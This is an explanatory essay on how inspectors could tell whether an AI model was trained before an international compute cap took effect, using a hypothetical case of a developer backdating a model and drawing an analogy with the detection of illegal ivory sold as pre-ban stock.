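# Proving that an AI model was trained before a compute cap took effect

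## Compute caps, exempt older models and the false date

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several researchers have proposed an international cap to slow or halt the development of AI too capable for people to control. By the date a cap took effect, called the cutoff, many models trained above the limit would already exist. If the treaty lets them stay in use, they become grandfathered models, which are lawful only because their developers trained them before the cutoff.

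A developer could exploit that exemption by backdating, which means training a model after the cutoff, in breach of the cap, and presenting it as an old one. An inspector who suspects backdating needs evidence that distinguishes a model that predates the cap from one with a false date. Hardly anyone has written about this exact problem, so answers rest largely on inference from broader work on how states could verify AI agreements.

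### Training and how to measure it

The models at issue are the large ones behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each consists mostly of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, computers run the model on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this across trillions of words. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work.

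Training a model produces a file of numbers that carries no reliable date. A copy made today is identical to one made last year, and whoever runs the computer can set the date shown on the file.

Pre-training is a model's long first run through text, and post-training is any training after that. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Newer methods, including post-training, can now use a significant amount of compute, and regulators' counts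 often leave that compute out.

Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that training consists of. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computing. Sixteen H100s, chips that Nvidia sells for AI work, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A thousand would need about twelve days. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most fully worked-out text of a compute cap to date.

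### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI, if built with anything like present methods, to lead to human extinction. They published their draft in November 2025. It would bind a coalition led by the United States and China, and it contains three limits:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
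- Nobody may carry out post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The definition of post-training includes any training of a model created before the agreement took force.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP that stay within those two limits need advance reporting, with all code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission.

The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas computing operations are fairly easy to define and count. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes the same kind of limit but points out that better data and algorithms keep improving models even under a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues try to address this weakness with a separate ban on research that makes training more efficient.

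Their main limit, 10^24 FLOP, is lower than the compute used to train some models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025. There would be more by the time a later treaty was signed. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, by the end of 2028. Developers have also moved well past the draft's limit. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that its leading models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit, and often considerably less.

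One reason to exempt these models is that developers have published the weights of many of them for anyone to download, and no authority can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues concede that they cannot stop people from using such models, so they aim only to prevent large modifications. The other reason is that people depend on existing services. The drafters see a legitimate case for continuing to run the current versions of ChatGPT and similar products, and they want the chance to keep using AI chips under supervision to help persuade countries to join.

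A stricter treaty could ban possession and use of every model trained with more compute than the cap allows, whatever its age. Training dates would then hardly matter. But the ban would be hard to enforce against copies already on private computers, and it would shut down services that millions of people use.

The leniency also depends on a judgement that may become outdated. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. They add that if using a model can cause catastrophic harm, controls on training are no longer enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors. Negotiators starting now might well exempt fewer old models or set stricter terms, but they would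 still need a way to establish when a model was trained.

The draft agreement's definition of post-training depends on whether a model existed before the agreement took force, but nothing in the draft explains how anyone would show this. States would have to hand over an inventory of their large chip clusters within 120 days, but no article requires a list of models. The tests in Article XIII apply only to models from declared training within the limits, so an unmodified older model above 10^24 FLOP would not be tested under that article. The drafters had a precedent for requiring a list in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they cite in support of numerical limits and which includes a table naming the ships that its parties had to scrap.

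The omission makes some sense, because the drafters want to catch illegal training while it happens, by gathering chips into declared facilities, posting inspectors there, re-running declared workloads and protecting whistleblowers. If all of that worked, no illegal model would exist and nobody would need to ask how old a model was. But Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects among the ways the agreement could fail, and they allow up to two years for finding the smallest clusters that the rules cover. A model from a hidden project is worth much less if its owner can never sell it or admit to using it, and backdating the model would let the owner do both.

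There could also be more than one cutoff date. The draft lets its technical body revise the limits as algorithms improve, and in an emergency the body's head could change them immediately for thirty days. If the limit fell from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, every existing model trained with compute between those limits would be grandfathered on the day of the change, raising the same question of whether it was trained before the cutoff.

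### What governments have agreed so far

No compute cap is in force. Existing laws that use a compute threshold allow training above it but attach duties. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra requirements on providers of models above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend roughly this use in *Training Compute Thresholds*, as a filter to select models for notification and closer testing.

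Limits on the pace of AI remain proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that would include speed limits, though he calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. Kaplan discusses an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would raise the same problem with dates if it exempted older models.

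In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The passages of their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain no limit on training. Talks in Shenzhen in November produced an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

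### A model with a false date

Suppose that a cap with the draft's limits takes effect on 1 January 2028. A developer called Larkfield trains a model called Heron in July and August of that year and finishes on 1 September, eight months after the cutoff. Larkfield then falsely claims that it finished Heron on 1 November 2027, two months before the cutoff, and had not got round to releasing it. The story sounds plausible because Larkfield did train other large models in 2027, when this was still legal.

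Say that Heron took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about two months' work for 10,000 H100s. That is fifty times the limit for a new model. It is also five hundred times what Larkfield could lawfully have spent on improving one of its real older models, so the lie is worth a great deal. Heron may benefit from newer methods too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, ten months of progress would make Heron about as good as a model trained with two and a half times the compute in the autumn of 2027. (A working ban on research would shrink this bonus.)

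Everyone agrees that Heron exists in September 2028, but its history over the previous ten months is disputed. How hard that dispute is to settle depends mainly on who outside Larkfield could have seen the model during that time. This way of ranking models is an inference from what outsiders could have kept, and does not appear in the draft.

A model's training date is easiest to prove if its weights were publicly released before the cutoff. If Larkfield had published Heron in November 2027, outsiders around the world would have identical copies, and some would have tested or modified them and written about it before the cutoff. Larkfield could not fabricate this evidence later without help from many people who have no reason to lie for it. Publishing the weights in September 2028 would let anyone inspect Heron, but it would not show that the model existed ten months earlier.

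Proving when a model was trained is harder when a company keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send in questions, as most providers of leading models do. Customers may have invoices, saved answers and test scores from before the cutoff. These records show that some model answered under a certain name, but not which weights produced the answers, since a provider can replace the weights without changing what customers see. Larkfield might therefore drop its story about an unreleased model and claim that Heron is the system its customers have been using since October 2027. An investigator would then have to compare the old answers with Heron's.

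A model that nobody outside the developer has seen leaves no independent trace of this kind. Every log, checkpoint and email that could support the date comes from the developer, which gains if the date is accepted. This situation is common, because leading laboratories hold models stronger than those they have released. Anthropic writes that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories, and proposes to publish measurements that would show some of it.

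Honest developers are most at risk here. A company that finished a secret model in November 2027 would have much the same kind of evidence as Larkfield, namely its own records and word. It could protect itself only by involving an outsider before the cutoff, for instance by depositing a hash, a short code computed from the weights file, with an official register. Independent evaluators inside the company might also serve as witnesses. Amodei wants laboratories to give such evaluators access like that of employees, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. Their job is to check safety, but an evaluator who had tested a model in November 2027 could also confirm that it existed then.

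## What counts as trained before the cap, and what kind of evidence shows it

Developers keep working on their models after pre-training, so a model tested in November 2027 may differ considerably from the version sold the following autumn. Before anyone can prove that a model is old enough, a treaty has to specify which point in the model's development must fall before the cutoff.

The existing drafts do not settle when a model counts as trained before the cap. The rule that any training of an older model counts as post-training also appears in *Article II*, the definitions in a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rule applies to an AI "created" before the treaty took effect, but the article does not define "created". Suppose a developer is halfway through a large run on the day the treaty takes effect. If the half-trained model already counts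 as created, the developer may use up to another 10^23 FLOP to train it under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. If a model is created only when its run ends, the developer has to stop at once.

### Four dates a rule could use

A rule could use the date when the developer began the run, finished the first large run, completed the exact weights now in use, or first released the model. Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, might have another large model, Plover, about which it has nothing to hide.

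| Date | Event | Does Plover qualify if the rule dates this event? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2027 | Pre-training begins | Yes |
| 10 December 2027 | Pre-training ends | Yes |
| 1 January 2028 | The cap takes effect | – |
| 20 January 2028 | Post-training ends, which fixes the weights in use | No |
| 3 March 2028 | Larkfield releases Plover | No |

Nobody disputes any fact in this table, and Plover is still lawful under two definitions and illegal under the other two.

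The most generous rule, and the easiest to abuse, counts a model as trained before the cap if its training run started before the cutoff. In December 2027 Larkfield could start two hundred runs, save one checkpoint from each, and spend the next few years continuing the most promising ones. This rule would need a separate limit on compute used after the cutoff, or the cap would constrain only developers who hadn't started runs in advance.

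The end of the first large run is closer to what a cap is meant to limit, since developers have usually used most of the compute by then. But the developer decides which stage to call pre-training. Larkfield could finish a modest first run in December, then use most of the compute in a later stage that it calls something else.

A rule about the exact weights leaves the least room for argument, since two files either match or differ. It is also very strict. If Larkfield retrained Plover slightly in 2028 so that it refused to help with weapons, the file would change and Plover would lose its exemption.

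A model's first release is the easiest date to prove, given the kinds of evidence available. Using that date disadvantages developers who had finished a model but not released it when the cap took effect.

A combination might work better than any single date. The treaty could exempt the weights as they stood at the cutoff and limit how much computing a developer may use to train them further. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this by limiting post-training, though it does not include the rule explicitly. Plover would qualify if its training in January used less than 10^23 FLOP. Larkfield would then have to prove that it had a particular checkpoint by 31 December, and that it produced the model on sale from that checkpoint with only a small amount of further training.

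### Earliest dates and latest dates

Archaeologists have names for the two kinds of evidence at issue. Suppose excavators at Pompeii find a coin from AD 64 in the rubble beneath a floor. The builders must have laid the floor in 64 or later, so the coin is a *terminus post quem*, Latin for "limit after which". Ash from the eruption of AD 79 lies on top of the floor, so the builders had finished by then. The ash is a *terminus ante quem*, or "limit before which". Together, these limits show that the builders laid the floor between 64 and 79.

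If a model can describe a flood in March 2028, that is no-earlier-than evidence, because the model cannot have finished training before the flood. A university's record that it downloaded a model's weights in November 2027 is no-later-than evidence, because it indicates that the weights existed by then.

Let *T* be the date of whichever event the rule uses, and *C* the cutoff. No-earlier-than evidence gives a lower bound, *T* ≥ *L*, and no-later-than evidence gives an upper bound, *T* ≤ *U*. A developer who wants the exemption claims that *T* < *C*.

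- If *U* < *C*, the claim is true.
- If *L* ≥ *C*, the claim is false.
- If all anyone has is a lower bound with *L* < *C*, the claim could be either.

People easily misread the dates of texts in a model's training data. Finding a thousand texts from 2026 shows that the developer finished the model in 2026 or later, possibly after the cap took effect.

The four events also happen in a fixed order, so proof that a model was released by a certain date shows that the earlier events had happened by then too. Proof that the public had Plover's weights in 2027 would therefore have satisfied any of the four rules. An electricity bill from September 2027 could show at most that a run had started.

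### Why inspecting a model can hardly show that it is old

Together, these points suggest an argument about what an inspector can learn from a model alone. The argument is inferred from the logic of dating and does not appear in either draft treaty.

1. A developer who claims the exemption says that the model existed before the cutoff, and only no-later-than evidence can show this.
2. Nearly everything that an inspector can find inside a model is no-earlier-than evidence.
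3. So inspecting the model can expose a false date but can hardly confirm a true one.

A developer might meet the need for no-later-than evidence without any dated trace of the model. Suppose inspectors could account for every large group of AI chips since 1 January 2028 and found no period in which anyone could have trained Heron. Heron would then have to be older, whatever its own records showed. A small group of chips would be far too slow to train it, since sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities, would need about a century to perform Heron's 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

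This reasoning is sound, but it still gives only an upper bound on the training date. It also depends on an accurate count of chips, and a single hidden cluster of 10,000 would invalidate it. A treaty could instead presume that a model was trained before the cap until an authority shows otherwise. That would shift the burden of proof without improving the evidence.

A developer can train only on things that already exist, so any recognisable ingredient of a model sets the earliest possible date for that model. To set a latest date, an inspector needs something that came from the model, such as a downloaded copy, a test score or an answer in a customer's files. Such evidence can exist only after the model does, and it is usually found outside the model.

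Many physical objects can be dated from their own material. An animal stops taking in radioactive carbon when it dies, and the carbon in its bones then decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can work out both an earliest and a latest date for its death. Model weights can't be dated this way because a file does not decay. A dated signature from an outside body can set a latest date for the file's creation, but the inspector then has to trust that body, and the signature would be just as useful on a separate sheet of paper.

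A model's lack of later knowledge is harder to dismiss. If Heron knows a great deal about events up to October 2027 and nothing about 2028, the obvious explanation is that Larkfield stopped training it in late 2027. How much this should persuade an inspector depends on how often a backdated model would show no traces of later events. Suppose the inspector starts out thinking that a true date and a false one are equally likely, and that a truly old model never shows such traces. If nine in ten backdated models showed them, finding none would raise the probability that Heron is old from 50 to 91 percent. If only one in ten did, the probability would rise to just 53 percent.

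These rates are invented, but the lower figure is safer to plan around. Larkfield chooses the training data and would know that inspectors look for later knowledge, so it could leave that knowledge out. It could also stick to training methods from 2027, so that nothing about Heron's design looked too modern. Heron would be weaker as a result, but still far above the cap.

A model can be right about events after its training date by luck, or because newspapers announced them years ahead. Someone guessing the winner of an evenly matched two-way election will be right half the time, but will get ten unrelated elections right only about once in a thousand attempts. To expose a false date, inspectors therefore need several facts that nobody could have foreseen.

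A more serious problem is that a model can fail the test even if its developer is honest. Larkfield was still training Plover on 20 January 2028, so Plover may well be able to describe what happened on New Year's Day. That would prove that Larkfield changed the weights after the cutoff, which settles the matter if the rule concerns exact weights but not if it concerns the end of pre-training. An inspector needs to know which event the law dates to tell whether such a trace shows a violation.

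Inspection is still necessary when good outside evidence exists. A download record from 2027 applies only to one particular file, and old test scores apply only to the model that produced them. Somebody has to check that Heron is that same model before the date of the outside record can be applied to it.

### Hard cases

Larkfield could train Heron in the summer of 2028 entirely on genuine texts that it collected before October 2027. An inspector who dated the model by its newest text would then get the date wrong, because developers keep old data. An archaeologist would make the same mistake by assuming that builders laid a floor in the year on a coin found beneath it, since people keep coins for decades.

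An old recipe causes a similar problem. Larkfield might have code, data and settings from 2027 for a planned run, with dates that outsiders can confirm, but not carry out the run until July 2028. The records would show that the recipe existed in 2027, but they would set no latest date for the weights. Heron would be a new model under all four rules, because even the start of the run would come after the cutoff.

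Larkfield might instead have completed the run in 2027, lost the file and trained the model again after the cap took effect. If the computers repeated every step exactly, the new file would be identical to the lost one, and a hash from 2027 would match both. The retraining would have broken the cap, but it would have produced a model that Larkfield had been entitled to keep. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether to punish the computing, the possession of the model, or both.

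Suppose that Larkfield deposits a hash with an official body in December 2027 but never shows anyone the file behind it. The hash of a trillion weights looks just like the hash of a photograph or a string of random characters, so the deposit proves only that Larkfield submitted a code that day. If Larkfield later hands over the weights and an official computes the same hash from them, the deposit becomes excellent no-later-than evidence, because Larkfield cannot build a new model to fit an old hash, even if it deposited a thousand hashes in advance. An official list that counted deposits as models when nobody had seen the files would include unchecked claims.

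A public release with thousands of dated copies is the strongest case, though who holds the copies matters more than how many there are. A thousand download records from Larkfield's own website count as only one source, because Larkfield controls them all. Copies held by people with no connection to one another are far better evidence, but they show only the age of the published file, and Larkfield might be running a newer model.

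### The EU's transitional rule dates release

European legislators faced a milder version of this problem and based their rule on a model's release date. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document how they built a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks. Article 111(3), in the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 111*), gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply if their model was on the market before 2 August 2025, regardless of when they trained it.

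In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article but left that paragraph unchanged. The regulation rewrote the neighbouring rule for high-risk AI systems, which include some recruitment and policing tools, and added a short grace period for labelling AI-generated content. Both provisions also depend on when a system reached the market. According to the preamble, the date for the first unit of a high-risk system applies to every later unit of the same design. A significant change to the design ends the grace period.

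The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define release for general-purpose models. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model reaches the market when its provider first supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Supplying it as a download, through a chatbot or through a programming interface all count. A model that only Americans could use in June 2025, and that reached Europeans in September, therefore counts as new.

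This choice makes most dates much easier to prove. A release leaves traces with customers, app stores and journalists, which are outside the provider's control. Release is also the last of the four events, so the same traces show that training had finished.

The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a provider uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Outsiders may never notice such use, in which case the model's release date is hardly easier to prove than its training date.

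The EU can also be relaxed about dates because a false one delays a provider's duties by two years at most. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions until 2 August 2026, so a provider that lied would escape only one year of possible fines, of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission also accepts that providers of older models may be unable to recover some information about their training data, and asks them to disclose and justify the gaps. Under a compute cap, a developer with gaps like these could lose the model.

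Another part of the EU's approach, its treatment of later training, would be dangerous to copy. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it counts everything the provider does to the model later as part of the same model. The grace period covers that whole life, and the guidelines don't limit how much training the provider may add. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), found that the guidelines only partly settle whether changes to an older model could end its exemption. If a compute cap worked this way, Larkfield could release a weak version of Heron in December 2027 and do most of the training the following summer.

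Models that existed on 2 August 2025 but had not reached the market get no extra time. The Commission invited providers that had trained such a model, or were training or planning one, to tell its AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration for companies that had never released a model in the most powerful class. For unreleased models in that class, it expected a formal notice within two weeks, including an estimate of the training compute. These notices give the Commission a dated description of an unreleased model, but they are weak evidence that the model existed, because a company had to file one even for a model it only planned to train.

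If the compute cap went by release date, Heron would be illegal even if it was finished but unreleased at the cutoff, as Larkfield originally claimed. No one would need to investigate that claim. Larkfield's other claim, that customers had been using Heron since October 2027, would still need checking.

But the rule would treat an honest developer with an unreleased model the same way. In the EU, that developer has to do its paperwork sooner, but under a cap it would lose a model it had trained lawfully. Laboratories would therefore have a strong reason to release whatever they had in the last weeks before the cutoff, including models they had held back as unsafe. A treaty could reduce that pressure by counting a deposit with the official register as release, provided officials could later check the deposited hash against the weights.

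## How illegal ivory was sold as pre-ban stock

Governments faced a similar problem when they agreed in 1989 to ban international trade in elephant ivory. Many still let shops sell ivory that had arrived before the ban, so dealers could pass off tusks from newly killed elephants as old stock. Investigators documented the fraud by recording dealers describing it, and laboratories measured the age of the ivory.

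### The register of 1986

Between 1970 and 1989, Africa lost half its elephants, perhaps 700,000 animals, mostly to supply the ivory trade, according to *Forest Elephant Crisis in the Congo Basin*. Governments tried to control the trade through the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which lists species in appendices with different levels of protection. From 1977 the African elephant was in Appendix II, which allowed a country to export ivory if it could show the exports did not threaten the species' survival.

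In 1985 the member states tightened these rules. Each African country with elephants had to set a yearly export quota, and each exported tusk had to be marked with a country code, a serial number, a year and a weight. Dealers elsewhere already held large stocks that no quota covered, so the members gave governments until 1 December 1986 to register existing stocks with the CITES Secretariat, the convention's permanent staff. Dealers could not re-export old stock that was not registered by then.

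According to CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987), the members wanted the register to stop countries from continually presenting newly acquired illegal ivory as "old stock". Twelve states and territories registered 118,884 tusks. Excluding those from Djibouti, whose claim was still in doubt, the tusks weighed about 654 tonnes. Singapore had 270.5 tonnes, Hong Kong 178.5 and Burundi 89.5, although none of the three was a natural source of African ivory.

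All of Burundi's ivory and most of Singapore's had left its country of origin illegally. The Secretariat registered it anyway, because the members had not required proof of legal origin and both countries had allowed imports without such proof. The delegates who adopted the rule knew it would let in some illegal ivory, but most did not realise how much there was.

Registration let dealers export this ivory openly. In an annex to the Secretariat's report, the trade analyst J. R. Caldwell estimated that dealers had stockpiled at least 400 to 500 tonnes in Burundi, Macau, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in about eighteen months. They had found it hard to sell since 1985, when Japan began requiring a valid export permit from the country of origin. At Caldwell's assumed price of $100 per kilogram, Burundi's registered tusks were worth about $9 million and Singapore's about $27 million.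 The elephant researcher Iain Douglas-Hamilton said the Burundi amnesty had made at least two millionaires. Singapore's dealers quickly sold most of their registered stock, mainly to Hong Kong and Japan, according to a later survey of the city's trade by Webber, Shepherd and Krishnasamy.

The deadline also set off a rush to move ivory, since any poached tusks that dealers could get to the right country by December 1986 would become saleable. This gave dealers a reason to keep buying poached tusks that year. A CITES officer had seen several times more ivory in Macau earlier in 1986 than the 22 tonnes registered there, and the Macau authorities suggested that smugglers had taken much of it to Singapore. Caldwell believed that at least 100 tonnes of Singapore's declared stock had recently arrived from Somalia, Burundi and Dubai.

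Some genuinely old ivory missed the registration deadline. Two owners in Djibouti had 301 tusks in a port warehouse, and shipping papers showed that the tusks had arrived in November 1981. The owners were abroad in 1986, and nobody registered the ivory for them. When they asked to export it in 1989, the Secretariat replied that only the full conference of member states could make an exception, according to CITES's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi and Djibouti* (1989).

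In Burundi, large-scale illegal trade continued after the government had promised to stop it. A new government banned the trade in November 1987 and put the remaining ivory under guard. By 1989 this second stock was about 84 tonnes, and private dealers owned two-thirds of it. The Secretariat had no doubt that the dealers' share came from illegal sources, but the dealers had import licences from the previous government, so the new government could not simply confiscate it.

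### What stayed on sale after the ban

In October 1989 the members of CITES moved the African elephant to Appendix I, which rules out commercial trade between countries. The change took effect on 18 January 1990. Britain opted out for six months on behalf of Hong Kong, then its colony, so that dealers there could export their stock, but the world market had collapsed and they exported less than nine tonnes.

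Nobody knew how much ivory Hong Kong had when the ban began. An early estimate put the stock at 670 tonnes, but a count in January 1990, after the government introduced licences, came to 474. Officials attributed the difference mainly to better data. *The Illusion of Control* (Knights, Hofford and colleagues, 2015), an investigation for the conservation group WildAid, reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, suspected dealers had smuggled the missing ivory to Japan. About 116 tonnes of the ivory officials counted had no CITES papers. Some of it had arrived before the convention applied, and dealers had lost the papers for other ivory as it changed hands.

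CITES covers trade between countries, so each government decided what its own shops could sell. According to WWF, Hong Kong let dealers trade freely in pre-CITES ivory but required a licence for ivory imported between 1976 and 1990. In the European Union, anyone could sell worked ivory acquired before 1947 without restriction, according to Earth League International's *Operation OX*. Sellers needed a government certificate for ivory acquired between 1947 and 1990. Japan did not make dealers prove that their products were legal, and TRAFFIC's *Ivory Towers* found that the country had no count of its whole tusks.

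### How dealers gave new ivory an old date

One method was to reuse documents. In late 1986 a Hong Kong dealer exported some ivory to Macau and then applied for permits for several more shipments. A computer record in Britain of every reported tusk number showed that many of the tusks listed for the new shipments had already appeared on the earlier permit, and Hong Kong cancelled the new permits. The check worked because officials had sent in the paperwork promptly, which many countries did not do.

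Matching numbers sometimes had innocent causes. People wrote the marks in felt pen, and others misread them. Two South African provinces gave several hundred tusks the same numbers by mistake, and a dealer in Sudan restarted at number one on each of five permits. An inspector who found a duplicate had to work out whether it was fraud or a mistake.

Carving a tusk removed its number. CITES had looser rules for worked ivory than for raw tusks, and Hong Kong required no CITES documents to import or export carved pieces. As controls on raw tusks tightened, dealers tried to set up carving workshops in the United Arab Emirates, Taiwan and West Africa. Knights and colleagues add that some of the "worked" ivory entering Hong Kong consisted of tusks roughly chopped into sections.

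After the ban, the same weakness affected Hong Kong's shops. Officials required serial numbers on whole tusks and larger cut pieces, but not on carvings. A dealer's licence was a single page with a name, an address and a total weight of ivory. *The Hard Truth* (Lo and Edwards, 2015), a report for WWF-Hong Kong, describes how an undercover investigator asked one trader whether all his stock was legal. The trader said it was, then explained that after a sale he could "use illegal ivory to make another item to top up my stock". As long as the total weight stayed within the licensed amount, the records would look correct.

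The government expected dealers to sell the old stock until none was left, but it set no deadline. Lo and Edwards give the registered quantities:

| Year | Registered ivory in Hong Kong (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1989 | 665 |
| 1990 | 463 |
| 1995 | 307 |
| 2000 | 261 |
| 2004 | 236 |
| 2008 | 232 |
| 2010 | 121.1 |
| 2011 | 116.5 |
| 2012 | 118.7 |
| 2014 | 111.3 |

Most of the large drop in the official total between 2008 and 2010 occurred because the law changed and officials stopped counting ivory registered for non-commercial purposes, not because ivory was sold. After that the total barely moved, even though Hong Kong had more ivory on display than any other city surveyed, with 30,856 pieces in 72 shops. Over 90 percent of buyers came from mainland China, and the number of visitors from there had roughly doubled since 2008.

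Knights and colleagues calculate that the stock should have run out by about 2004 if dealers had kept selling at their earlier rate. This is weak evidence on its own, since the ban had ruined demand and slow sales in the late 1990s are plausible. The figures after 2010 are more suspicious, because dealers reported that their stock fell by less than ten tonnes in four years, during a boom. However, most pieces on display were small, so a shop could sell many without using much ivory.

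The rise between 2011 and 2012 is also odd, because no one could lawfully add imported ivory to a closed stock. The total could still grow innocently, since dealers could move ivory from commercial to personal use and back again. The government kept no figures for ivory held outside the licences, which made it easier for a dealer to bring in new ivory and claim it was old stock returning to the business.

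The recorded conversations need some caution, because WWF-Hong Kong and WildAid both wanted a ban on sales, and a trader hoping for a large order might exaggerate. The two groups also used some of the same undercover footage, so their reports are not independent accounts of what dealers said. The Hong Kong government maintained that there was no evidence that its legal trade provided cover for smuggled ivory. But it did not routinely test the age of ivory on sale, and it had only eight inspectors for all the shops selling products from endangered species.

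A court case later provided firmer evidence. Two men were selling ivory at a licensed Hong Kong shop, and forensic tests showed that some of it dated from after 1990. The court convicted both men but fined them only a few thousand Hong Kong dollars each, according to Eco-Business' *Hong Kong ivory traders encouraging buyers to smuggle ivory*.

Dealers could also lie about what kind of ivory they were selling. Mammoth ivory, which people dig out of frozen ground, was legal to trade. Knights and colleagues recorded a shopkeeper offering to list elephant ivory as mammoth on an invoice so that a customer could take it abroad. In Europe, sellers could avoid needing a certificate by calling a piece an antique from before 1947.

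Some sellers who claimed to have old stock were probably telling the truth. When researchers visited 100 shops in Singapore in 2012, they found 365 ivory items in 19 of them, and every seller said the ivory predated the ban. Webber and colleagues thought this was probably true of most pieces, because the number on display had fallen by almost 95 percent in ten years, sellers complained that few people wanted ivory, and the city no longer had any known carvers. The researchers did not date the pieces, but Singapore's shops looked much more like they were selling off old stock than Hong Kong's did.

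### Carbon from nuclear tests

Elephants take in carbon-14, the radioactive carbon that archaeologists use to date old bones, by eating plants that have absorbed it from the air. Half of it takes more than 5,000 years to decay, so a tusk loses less than half a percent of its carbon-14 in thirty years, which is far too little to show whether the elephant died before or after 1990.

Nuclear weapons tests made it possible to date recent ivory more precisely than radioactive decay allows. Tests above ground, mainly in the early 1960s, nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air. The level has fallen ever since, as the oceans exchange carbon with the air and burning fossil fuels adds carbon with no carbon-14. Scientists have measured this rise and fall, called the bomb curve, and can match the carbon in a piece of ivory to a point on it.

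Cerling, Barnette and colleagues (2016), in *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations*, adapted the method to elephants. Elephants eat bark and wood, whose carbon may have left the air years earlier, so a direct comparison with the air makes ivory look up to two years too old. To correct for this, the researchers measured 14 elephant hairs collected on known dates between 2001 and 2013. Over that period they found a nearly straight line:

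F = 11.09197 − 0.0049928 × year

F is the carbon-14 level relative to a standard natural level of 1. A tusk with a reading of 1.06 would date from about 2009, and the reading falls by about 0.005 for each later year.

A single carbon-14 reading can fit two dates, because the level in the atmosphere rose through the same values in the 1950s and early 1960s that it later fell through. Comparing two layers of the same tusk shows which date is right. Tusks grow from the inside, around a hollow called the pulp cavity, so the innermost layer is the newest. If it contains less carbon-14 than the outer layers, the tusk grew while the level was falling. The researchers found this pattern in every tusk they sampled more than once, and assumed that the others were also from the period of decline.

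They then dated 231 tusks from 14 large shipments seized between 2002 and 2014. They sampled the wall of each tusk's pulp cavity to estimate when the elephant died. About 90 percent of the tusks came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure. Only one came from an elephant that had died more than six years before, at roughly 19 years. The method has an error of about a year, so the estimated dates of death for a few tusks fell some months after the seizure.

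The carbon results are strong evidence that smugglers were moving ivory from recently killed elephants. They are weaker evidence of false dates, because the researchers tested smuggled shipments and did not follow any tusks into licensed shops. A licensed dealer with old stock was well placed to sell the new ivory, but the carbon results cannot show how often that happened.

### The tusks from Burundi

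Later tests did find old ivory. Cerling, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles*, examined four shipments seized between 2017 and 2019. Three contained mostly fresh ivory. In the fourth, seized in Uganda, nine of the eleven tusks tested were more than 30 years old. Some tusks in that shipment had CITES marks from the stock that Burundi had supposedly kept in sealed containers since 1989. The researchers chose equal numbers of marked and unmarked tusks, so their sample does not show how much of the shipment was old.

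Ivory from the same stock had already turned up in Kampala in 2016, when undercover agents caught two traffickers with 250 kilograms of ivory, according to Conservation Action Trust's *The Enterprise*. A carbon test would have supported a claim that such tusks predated the ban, but they were still illegal to export, and somebody had apparently stolen them from a guarded store.

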